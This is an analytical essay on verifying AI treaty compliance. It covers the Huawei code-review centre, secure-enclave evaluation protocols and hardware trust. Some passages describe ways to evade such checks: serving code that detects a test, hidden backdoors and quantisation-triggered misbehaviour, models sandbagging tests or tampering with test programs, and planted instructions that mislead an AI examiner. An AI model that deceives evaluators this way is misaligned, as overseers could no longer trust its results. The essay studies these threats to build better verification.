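Imitating a model by training on its outputs can be cheap. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, then used them to train a small Meta model to follow instructions in much the same way. The examples took up about 20 megabytes, so the 1-gigabyte daily limit would have allowed about fifty times as much data out. Berkeley researchers soon found that such imitations tended to copy the original's style better than its knowledge, which suggests that a serious copy takes far more data. Some rivals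 may be collecting that data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Deeper access makes imitation more efficient. A single answer gives the new model the token that came next, while a full list of probabilities also gives it the original model's ranking of the other 100,000 or so tokens. The written reasoning adds the intermediate steps.

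Checking the outputs won't prevent this, because each answer is harmless alone and the answers become valuable only in bulk. The service has to limit the number of questions, watch for patterns that look like data-gathering, and keep as many answers as possible on the server. The sealed test in the invented clause carries little risk, because it is short and State B never reads the answers. An open-ended search for a model that fails on purpose would be much riskier, since the examiners might want 100,000 answers and the service would find it hard to justify refusing.

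How much State A should worry depends on who else can use the model. If State A sells the model to the public, State B can already collect answers through ordinary accounts, so a few thousand more from an examiner make little difference. If only 50,000 officials use the model, the examiner may be State B's only chance to learn from it.

### The European power to demand access

Most of the access described so far depends on the developer's consent, but the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand access. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested do not settle whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

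The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or activations, but that wording probably covers a service like NDIF. The Commission can also appoint experts to do the evaluation for it, if they have relevant expertise and are independent of AI developers. Each request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

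These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By late November the Commission did not appear to have announced any use of Article 92, although it could have approached a company privately. The Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal request, and a company that expects to lose may well cooperate at that stage.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also make a softer commitment to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code says that appropriate access may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't say what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose reading these as three levels: queries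 with minimal information, partial access to internals with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information. On that reading, a company could offer only queries and still claim to follow best practice.

Article 92 is a closer precedent for a treaty than it may look. Most of the companies it could affect are American, so it lets one government examine models that another country's companies built. The leverage is access to a large market, as it was in the deal over Chinese audit papers. But the Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If State A built a model only for its intelligence agencies, a power copied from Article 92 would not let State B examine it.

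## Running a source-code evaluation centre for a distrusted vendor

Article 92 lets the European Commission seek access to source code, and State B might ask for similar access to State A's. It would need a secure place to read the code, people able to understand it, and a way to check that State A was running it. Britain has faced all three problems. In November 2010 a centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine software from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment was already part of British phone and broadband networks. The government feared that China might use the equipment to spy on those networks or disrupt them.

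The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) is probably the best-documented case of a country reading the code of a company it distrusts, because the centre's overseers published its findings in unusual detail.

### An examiner that the vendor owned

Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018. But the British government decided who could work there. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level required for members of the intelligence services. Clearance usually took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they had it. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), three recruits failed to get clearance and had to leave. GCHQ also led the appointment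 of senior staff.

The building had to satisfy both sides. British security teams approved it for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all the company's source code.

A letter from Huawei's headquarters gave the centre's managing director authority over spending, hiring and purchasing. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young sent vetted auditors, at the government's expense, to check whether Huawei had interfered. They looked at budgets, recruitment, planning and reporting, and at whether Huawei delivered code and equipment on time. The NCSC separately reviewed the quality of the technical work.

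The auditors found only minor problems. In 2019, Huawei received three reports of low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the phone companies did, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat. In December 2020, the letter of authority expired, and Huawei was late in issuing the next one. An examiner that relies on the company it examines for money and legal authority is exposed to pressure, even if nobody applies any.

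From 2014 an oversight board supervised the arrangement and advised the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, Huawei, and phone companies including BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed. Its reports from 2018 to 2021 were unanimous, so the Huawei executives on the board agreed to harsh criticism of their company.

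### How the staff examined code

The NCSC, the phone companies and the centre drew up a yearly programme, and the NCSC had the final say. It wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Staff studied some products in isolation and also tested whole systems on copies of the phone companies' networks. Huawei's products contained too much code for people to read line by line, so the centre built tools to scan all of it and flag suspicious parts for analysts.

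The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. It could delay telling Huawei about a flaw of national importance while Britain protected its networks, and did so in 2019. This exception makes sense if a hostile government might learn of the flaw from the vendor.

The NCSC's engineers also met Huawei in Shanghai in June 2018, where Huawei described how it managed software from other suppliers and offered evidence that staff followed the process. The engineers then chose a component themselves, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, and had Huawei's live development database searched for it. The searches showed, as the presentation had not, that Huawei's products could use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

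### What they found

The HCSEC Oversight Board was still satisfied in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the arrangement had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. A year later it offered "only limited assurance", mainly because the centre could not show that the code it examined was the code in British networks, and because some important third-party software would lose its normal support in 2020 while Huawei's products would stay in use longer.

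The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems during 2018. Its study of two successive versions of the software for a 4G base station shows what reading code can reveal:

- The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. Fixing a flaw in OpenSSL meant finding and repairing every affected copy.
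- The newer version had only six full copies, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.
- On a circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe variants. These do not check whether the data fits in the space available, so an attacker may be able to overwrite whatever is stored next to it.
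- Some code gave an unsafe function a name that began with "SAFE_LIBRARY". A programmer using it, or an auditor searching for unsafe functions by name, would think the problem had gone.

The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. But the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. It described them as failures of basic engineering that many kinds of attacker could exploit.

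Huawei (2019) claimed that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the board had not gone that far. A deliberate backdoor can look exactly like a careless mistake, and code with hundreds of mistakes is a good place to hide one. Huawei had a better argument when it challenged its competitors to open their code too, as the South China Morning Post reported. Without comparable studies of other manufacturers, the reports show that Huawei's engineering was poor but not how much worse it was than anyone else's.

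Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The NCSC thought Huawei had set a budget but had no plan for using it, and the next year's results supported its doubts. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment that forced phone companies to take "extraordinary action". Huawei's fix for them also added a command that could switch off other layers of protection.

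### Matching the source to the software in use

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The staff in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. Huawei could in principle have shown the staff clean source code and shipped binaries built from different code.

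A reproducible build closes this gap. It works as follows:

1. The vendor hands over all the source code, with the exact compiler, settings and other tools it used.
2. The examiner compiles the code on its own machines.
3. It compares the result with the binary that the vendor ships, for example by computing the hash of each.
4. If they match, the shipped binary came from the code the examiner read, or from code that compiles to exactly the same thing.

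Ordinary builds often fail this comparison even when no one has tampered with the code. A compiler may write the date into the binary or process files in a different order each time, and changing one bit changes the hash. Developers who want reproducible builds have to remove every such variation. The Banbury centre settled for a weaker standard, "binary equivalence", which allowed differences that Huawei could explain.

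The staff first tried to show equivalence in 2011 and could not, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei did not promise the full code until December 2016 and finished delivering it in 2017, so the centre examined incomplete code for most of its first seven years.

The full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own builds. The NCSC and the centre picked four products for a trial, and by early 2018 one, a broadband product, could be rebuilt from source. No phone company could install that version because it depended on software that British networks did not have. When the centre investigated the wider failure, it found leftovers from old builds on the machines that compiled the code, several copies of the same tools, and compilers that gave different results from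 the same input. It had reported many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected the findings.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | Board's conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No new ones confirmed | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Known faults repaired, no overall rise in quality |

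The pandemic explains the drop in evaluations in 2020. By then Huawei had committed to equivalence for every official release it sold to British phone companies, but as of the 2020 report it was still doing this as a special project for Britain. The NCSC doubted that this arrangement would last.

Even a perfect match does not show whether the source is any good, as the NCSC stressed. The match can also hide a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code of the program or the compiler. If the vendor's compiler does this and the examiner uses it, both binaries will contain the backdoor and will still match. The examiner also has to check that the matched binary is the one running in the network, which for a distant computer usually requires attestation.

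### Who decided about Huawei

The board had no power over purchases. Phone companies chose their own equipment, within limits that ministers set. In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and to cap its share of the rest, on condition that the centre continued its work. In July it banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered phone companies to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

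American sanctions prompted the change. In May 2020 the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts, and the NCSC doubted that it or the centre could provide enough assurance about some of them. American officials and many Conservative MPs had also been pressing for a ban. The board said it had no input into the government's decisions that year. The centre had thoroughly documented the flaws over nine years of reading code, but Huawei lost its place mainly because of the sanctions.

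The sanctions also delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools, because it was on the American blacklist as part of Huawei's British company. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, moving the centre to a separate company was the only way to keep it going. The centre moved on 1 November 2020, although Huawei remained the indirect owner. Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* shows that the new company had existed since January. In the same year, a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to examine, and the board insisted that this must not happen again.

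The 2021 report appears to be the board's last. The company still exists, since it filed accounts for 2024 and a routine statement in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. The filings don't show how much code its staff examine, but they probably have less work each year as phone companies remove the equipment.

### Three other designs

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky lets outsiders inspect its code, but no government has a permanent team doing so. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The company responded with a programme of "transparency centres", the first of which opened in Zurich in 2018. Governments and business customers can visit to read Kaspersky's source code, software updates and threat-detection rules, and can compile the code to compare it with the released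 product.

Kaspersky offered independent checks of its software, but in June 2024 the US Commerce Department decided that nothing short of a ban would be enough and prohibited its sale to Americans. The department argued that the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate, and that antivirus software gives its maker deep access to a computer and the power to add malicious code or withhold updates. That September, many American customers found that an automatic update had replaced Kaspersky with another company's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky was trying to keep them protected after the ban, but the replacement also showed that whoever controls updates can replace a program that others have already inspected.

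Microsoft lets governments examine its code with their own experts. Since 2003 its Government Security Program has let approved governments read the code of Windows and other products, and Russia and China joined in the first year. Microsoft later set up supervised reading rooms, including one in Beijing in 2016, where officials can study the code but cannot take a copy. Its joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company also produced a version of Windows 10 for the Chinese government. China still wanted to stop depending on Microsoft. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese government had told public offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years.

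TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, spent years negotiating with the American government over a plan for the American software company Oracle to inspect the app's source code, compile it and send the resulting app to the app stores. Because Oracle would compile the binary itself, it would not need to check that the binary matched the source.

The government rejected the plan as insufficient. In 2024 the Justice Department told a court that TikTok's source code had two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated reviewing it would take three years. At 200 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful human review, one person would need about 5,500 years, so Oracle must have been counting on automated tools. ByteDance would also have kept changing the code during the review.

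Congress instead passed a law banning TikTok in the US unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the app's American data, security and recommendations. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Oracle still reviews the code, but it now owns part of the business it is checking. The venture also said it would retrain the recommendation system on American users' data. Because this system is a learned model, reviewers could not tell from its code alone why it recommends one video over another.

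### When the reader is the threat

Inspectors can also use what they learn from source code to attack the software. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Western companies, including Cisco, IBM and SAP, had let Russian reviewers examine the source code of security products and other software. Russia required the reviews before approving the products for sale, and said it was looking for backdoors that foreign spies might use. Some of the reviewers worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, or for private laboratories that it had approved. Symantec had stopped taking part because it did not consider one laboratory independent enough of the government.

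That October, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let Echelon, a Russian company working for a Russian defence agency, review ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Echelon's president said he had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but only after telling the developer and getting its permission. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said the reviewers had worked under its supervision at a site outside Russia and could not remove any code. These precautions prevent reviewers from copying code but not from remembering flaws they find.

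Reuters found no hack that resulted from these reviews, but the fear of one was reasonable. In 2018 Congress required suppliers to tell the Pentagon if they had let certain foreign governments examine their code. British reviewers of Huawei's code had a similar advantage over the company, and occasionally used it when they delayed reporting a flaw.

### Reading an AI developer's code

Much of this would work for the code that trains and runs an AI model. Under the invented clause, State A could cheat by adding a few lines of ordinary code to the program that serves the model. The added code could detect the sealed test and send its questions to a weaker model, or insert a hidden instruction to answer badly. State B's examiners could find either change by reading the code. They could also check that the safety filter runs on every request, and use a reproducible build to confirm that the program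 in the data centre came from the code they had read.

The examiners could not read the model's weights the way they read source code. A programmer who sees an unsafe function with "SAFE" in its name can tell what is wrong, but a list of a trillion weights contains no names, comments or separate instructions. If State A trained the model to fail chemistry questions, no single weight would show it. The examiners would have to test the model by asking it questions, fine-tuning it or probing its activations.

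Testing can miss things that someone hid on purpose. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and others proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor in a model that no feasible number of queries will reveal. The altered model behaves like the original unless an input carries a secret signal, which works like a digital signature and is practically impossible to guess. Good answers on every test therefore can't rule out a backdoor, though the proof doesn't show that anyone has planted one in a large language model.

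Training is the nearest equivalent of compiling, since it turns code and data into weights. Re-running a stretch of training between two checkpoints is therefore the closest thing to a reproducible build. But as with Huawei's compilers, the same inputs may not give exactly the same result, and State A might be able to hide a small change within the agreed tolerance.

Huawei's case suggests checking that the source code matches the deployed program before reviewing it for flaws. The Banbury staff spent years looking for flaws in incomplete code that they could not link to the equipment in use. State B's examiners should probably refuse to start reading until they have built State A's serving program themselves and compared it with the one in the data centre. They should also choose their own samples, as the NCSC did in Shanghai.

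The two states would find it harder to agree on what to do about ordinary bugs. An examiner who finds a security flaw in State A's serving program may have found a way to steal the weights. State A would want the examiner to report it at once and tell nobody else. Britain could insist on hearing first because the flaws were in its own networks, but State B could not give that reason. The annex could require examiners to report flaws to State A, and to tell State B only about those that affect the test.

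The Banbury centre aimed to examine each product every two years, but an AI developer may change its serving software every day. The annex could require State A to submit each new version before using it, with a list of changes so that the examiners need not start again. An urgent security fix could not wait for the examiners, so State A might install it immediately and submit the code within a week. During that week, State B would have to accept that nobody outside State A had checked the running program.

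## Testing a model inside a secure enclave

State B's examiners can read State A's serving program, but they have to run the model to learn how many of the 1,000 hazard questions it can answer. The test needs State A's weights and State B's questions, and neither state will give its part to the other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, because their independence and results are harder to trust without it. A secure enclave would let the two states run the model on the questions inside a machine that neither can see into.

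We assume for now that the hardware works as its makers claim: the chip keeps its private key secret, encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, and signs only true reports about the software it has loaded. Rival states would have good reason to doubt all of this, but a test could go wrong in many ways even with a perfect chip.

### The protocol, step by step

Trask and colleagues set out a protocol for the Google DeepMind pilot, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, give a similar one. Applied to the invented clause, with a few additions, it would go like this:

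1. Both states commit to their files. State A publishes a hash of the weights, and State B publishes a hash of the questions and the answer key. Neither can now swap in a different file unnoticed.
2. Both states inspect the test program and the operating system beneath it. Each builds the whole package from source and works out the hash that the chip should report. This stops either state from hiding an instruction that copies the other's secrets. The approved system also has no remote login, because an administrator who could log in might change the program after the chip had signed its hash.
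3. The enclave starts and the chip attests. Besides the hashes of each layer of software, its signed report contains a new public key made inside the enclave and a random number from each state. The random numbers stop the machine's owner from reusing a report from an earlier, honest run. Because the report contains the public key, the owner can't substitute its own key and read what the states send.
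4. Each state checks the report for itself and then releases its secrets. The encrypted weights may already be on the machine, in which case State A sends only the key that unlocks them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute fellowship, warns against loading weights any earlier, since they would then be in a machine that nobody outside had checked.
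5. The program hashes the decrypted files and stops if they do not match the commitments. This catches a state that committed to one file and uploaded another.
6. The test runs with no connection to the outside. Schnabl and colleagues put the model and the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area within the enclave, so that malicious code in either cannot alter the record.
7. Only the agreed answer leaves. The enclave signs a certificate that lists the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions, followed by "pass" or "fail". State A cannot change the answer or attach it to another model.
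8. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the key that encrypted its memory. Nobody can then recover the questions to train on, or the weights to steal.

Someone outside the enclave could still time the run and estimate how much the model wrote. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, address this by making their models produce a fixed number of tokens for every answer, padding the short ones.

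Wiping the machine also erases any count of earlier attempts, so State A could restart the enclave and repeat the test until the model passed by luck. This is a realistic worry. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. The secretariat that stores the certificates could log each attempt before it starts, and the enclave could run only with a signed entry from that log.

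State A may also object to the second step, because the code that runs its model can contain valuable methods. The Google DeepMind protocol's solution relies on the fact that any program breaks down into simple operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are not secret. State A could black out the sensitive parts of its code, and the enclave would then check that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

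The approved list protects State B's questions but not the accuracy of the result. Hidden code using only ordinary arithmetic could detect a chemistry question and spoil the answer. State B would at least want proof that State A's public service runs the same hidden code, so that any spoiling affects real users too. Even then, the code might respond to something unique to the test, such as the way State B words its questions.

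### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

The certificate applies to one file of weights. State A could test that file honestly and then give its 50,000 officials a different model, so State B needs evidence from the machines that serve those officials.

Schnabl and colleagues extend their protocol to those machines, which are also enclaves. Before accepting requests, each machine fetches the signed test result from a public log, loads the model's weights and hashes them. If the hash differs from the one in the log, the machine stops. If they match, a user can get a signed receipt with every answer, linking the model, its test result, the question and the reply. If the model gave someone instructions for making a nerve agent, the receipt would show which model it was and how it had scored on the test.

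Commercial services already do part of this. Gloria Z describes private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the smaller company Tinfoil, in which the user's software checks an attestation before opening a session. These companies want to convince customers that they cannot read private conversations. An inspector could make the same check to find out which model is running, so a treaty could use equipment that companies have their own reasons to install.

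But the hash has to cover more than the weights, because developers can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights' hash. They can use a hidden instruction, a filter, a search tool or an adapter, which is a small file of adjustments that the machine loads alongside the weights. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and found that settings outside the measured software were an important source of weaknesses. Duddu and He include the adapter in their hash, and State B would want it to cover the filter, the tools and the settings too.

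Hashes taken at loading may also miss later changes. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model tampered with its test program, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Gloria Z points out, however, that a compromised operating system could alter files after the chip has measured them. The machine would halt only if something kept checking the hashes during the run.

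A more ordinary problem is that compression can change a model's score. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave do this and sign a statement that the smaller file came from the larger one. They treat a test of the smaller file as a reasonable approximation for the larger, but in their trial the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark and the uncompressed one 58.9%. A model that would score 215 on the hazard test at full precision might therefore pass when compressed. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich also showed that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. State B should therefore insist on testing the exact file that State A serves.

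State A could also direct known inspectors to an honest server and everyone else to a different one. A public service can make this harder by using relays that hide who is asking. Relays would not help much if the only users are officials who work for State A, so the joint team that guards the test computer would have to pick servers at random and request attestations from them.

Even a full set of accurate attestations doesn't show what else is running. The owner of a machine can start a second, isolated system on it and run another model there. Gloria Z calculates that in a data centre with 10,000 chips, 1% of the capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the ceiling for training runs in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. One proposed check requires a chip to do a quick calculation using the weights that are supposed to be in its memory.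 If another model has taken their place and the approved weights are stored elsewhere, the answer will arrive late.

Some rules are about how State A made the model, so the verifier also needs evidence connecting the model to its training. An enclave could in principle run the training itself and sign a statement that certain code and data produced certain weights, but this would mean putting thousands of chips inside enclaves for months. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) suggests a less demanding arrangement. The developer trains on its own hardware, which records hash commitments during training. Later, the developer brings the data to a neutral data centre guarded by both sides. The centre checks the data against the commitments and runs the verifier's tests. The rival has to trust only that the commitments are genuine and complete, and the secret material goes no further than the neutral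 centre.

### What the demonstrations achieved

Three trials have put parts of the protocol into practice.

| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology data set | One Nvidia H100 chip | 71 seconds to transfer, run and return |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | Four ordinary processor cores | 1.84 tokens a second |
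| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased MLCommons and Singaporean prompts | One Nvidia H100 chip | None reported |

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, a program for running approved code on data that its owners keep private. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the 2024 trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of public data in place of the British institute's confidential questions. One researcher wrote the test program using fake versions of the model and the questions, and both organisations then reviewed and approved it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers ran for 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The researcher could also see the model's full design,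 which a developer would usually want to hide.

Harack wrote in April 2026 that this approach "could be applied at scale today". That seems reasonable for a small commercial model, but a trial with GPT-2 and five rows of data is weak evidence for much more. OpenMined says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial did not achieve its main aim of having two organisations protect real secrets.

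Schnabl and colleagues tested more of the protocol on a larger model. Their enclave ran on Amazon's cloud without a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. If the model wrote 200 tokens for each of State B's 1,000 questions, the test would take about 30 hours in the enclave and about 17 minutes on the GPU they used for comparison. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, and the GPU cost $0.12.

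The enclave accounted for little of that difference. The same model on four similar cores outside an enclave produced 2.04 tokens a second, so the enclave slowed it by only about 10%. Nvidia puts the slowdown on its confidential GPUs at under 5%. The reports on the two OpenMined trials cite this figure, but neither trial measured it.

The 2026 trial was the first of the three to protect real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). AVERI used prompts that MLCommons had never run through any model, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. Until then, Google had relied on contracts and a promise not to log outsiders' prompts.

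The evaluators still had to place a lot of trust in Google in this trial. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its code for running the model was too difficult to rewrite using open functions, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or restrict it to an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. An evaluator that mainly fears an accidental leak into training data can reasonably do so, but State B could not, because State A would be supplying the model, the machine and the proof that the machine was trustworthy. The trial also included no check that the tested weights were the ones Google serves to the public.

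Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review have replaced computing cost as the main obstacle. This fits the 28-minute call in 2024, when there was hardly anything to review. Two governments would probably spend months on the first version of the program and then argue over every update.

### Models too large for one chip

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. The H100 in the Google DeepMind trial has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. Scher and Thiergart described Nvidia's confidential mode as limited to a single GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues said much the same in 2025. If that had remained true, the protocol could not have been used on the models that most concern governments.

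That limit no longer holds. Nvidia added a mode that joins eight H100-generation chips in one protected system, although it does not encrypt traffic on the fast links between them. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt those links. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, would protect the whole rack. Its roughly 20,000 gigabytes of GPU memory are more than enough for a trillion-parameter model.

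These are the manufacturer's descriptions of its own products. No published test between two organisations appears to have used more than one GPU, and Trask and colleagues list clusters of many machines as their next step. Larger systems may also leak information in new ways. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a model's design, and encrypting the messages would not hide when they were sent.

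### An AI model as the examiner

A test program can mark short answers, but it can't read State A's training logs and judge whether engineers taught the model to fail. People could do this, but they would remember the logs afterwards. Researchers have therefore proposed putting a second AI model in the enclave to read the secrets, answer an agreed question, and keep nothing.

In January 2025, Ilia Shumailov and others made the general case for using a capable model that both sides trust, with no memory between tasks and strict limits on what information may leave. A month later, *NDAI Agreements*, by Matthew Stephenson and others, applied a similar approach to the sale of inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. The paper proposes that AI agents for the two sides meet in an enclave, where the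 inventor's agent reveals the idea and the agents negotiate a price. If they fail to agree, the enclave deletes everything. The paper models this arrangement economically and finds that limits on what an agent may pay or accept preserve most of the benefit even if the agents make mistakes.

Duddu and He built a working version on a single H100, using three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, a party supplied a private document and others asked questions about it. In another, several parties supplied private lists, and the model reported only the categories that the lists had in common. The researchers then wrote questions designed to extract the secrets. Without defences, the models revealed secret items in 49% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the task. An enclave does not prevent this, because the secrets leave in the permitted output.

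The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check every answer and rewrite any that contained a secret. Leaks fell to 5% of answers or fewer on average. An answer that had taken 2 or 3 seconds now took about 11, or about 40 if rewritten.

This is a large improvement, but it isn't good enough for a treaty. If 3% of answers leak something and State B can ask 100 questions, it has about a 95% chance of getting at least one leak. The data's owner also had to mark the secrets in advance, which is easy for names and places but much harder for an engineering insight spread across thousands of log entries. Qwen3-8B was used both to guard against leaks and to judge whether paraphrased secrets had got through, so it may have missed some of the same leaks in both roles.

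Limiting the examiner's output further, to only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", would ensure that it reveals very little about State A's methods. But State B would then be relying on a verdict without reasons, and both states would have to trust the model that produced it.

That trust would be hard to establish. Attestation can show which model read the logs, but not whether it interpreted them correctly or whether someone had trained it to ignore certain signs. State B would suspect an examiner supplied by State A of being too lenient, while State A might expect one supplied by State B to flag every log as suspicious. They could choose a public model that both have studied, but careful study may still miss a well-hidden backdoor. State A could also plant a sentence in its own logs telling the examiner that everything is in order, and current models sometimes follow instructions they find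 in documents.

The scheme in *NDAI Agreements* can tolerate mistakes because a limit on spending also limits the loss. If an AI examiner wrongly labels a weapons-capable model "not suspicious", the harm has no such limit. The examiner may therefore be more useful for choosing which logs the joint team should look at than for giving the final answer.

### A valid certificate for a poor test

If the hardware and the protocol both work, the certificate proves that the agreed program, given certain weights and questions, counted no more than 200 correct answers. It would still be valid if the answer key listed "ethanol" and the program marked "ethyl alcohol" wrong, or if the questions covered textbook facts but left out the practical steps that people get stuck on when they try to make a weapon. State A could not find either mistake by inspecting the program, because State B keeps the questions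 and the answer key secret.

The protocol also does not stop a model from deliberately underperforming on tests. Schnabl and colleagues mention this as a problem with audits, but their enclave would record and sign the low score like any other.

The enclave would make it safer for the agreed program to fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out hidden chemistry abilities, because the more dangerous copy would exist only inside the enclave and would disappear when the machine shut down. But full fine-tuning takes several times as much memory as answering questions. For State A's largest models, it would need the multi-GPU enclaves that no two organisations have yet tried together.

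## Finding hardware that rival states would both accept

The sealed test works only if the chip leaks no secrets and signs only true reports. So the two states have to agree on hardware as well as a program, but most of the chips they could use come from companies that one of the governments can pressure.

### What a root of trust rests on

When State B checks an attestation, it follows a chain of signatures. The chip's key signs the report, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for that key. State B is therefore relying on the manufacturer for three things:

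- The key: each chip left the factory with its own secret key, and nobody kept a copy.
- The signing service: the manufacturer certifies only keys that are really inside its chips, and nobody else can use the service.
- The design: the chip has no hidden way to read protected memory or sign a false report.

An outsider can't confirm any of these from the signature. Gloria Z points out that a forger doesn't need to steal a chip's key, because anyone who can certify a new key can also produce valid attestations.

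Suppose State A is the United States, and the test runs on Nvidia chips. The American government could secretly order Nvidia to certify an extra key, then use it to sign a "pass" for a test that never took place. The certificate China received would look valid. If State A were China and the chips came from Huawei, the United States would have the same worry.

Both governments have already acted on doubts like these. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location, and the regulator was worried about tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that, from late 2027, stops federal agencies from buying certain electronics containing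 chips from three Chinese manufacturers.

Neither case shows that anyone planted a backdoor, but tampering with hardware in transit has a documented precedent. Papers that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it.

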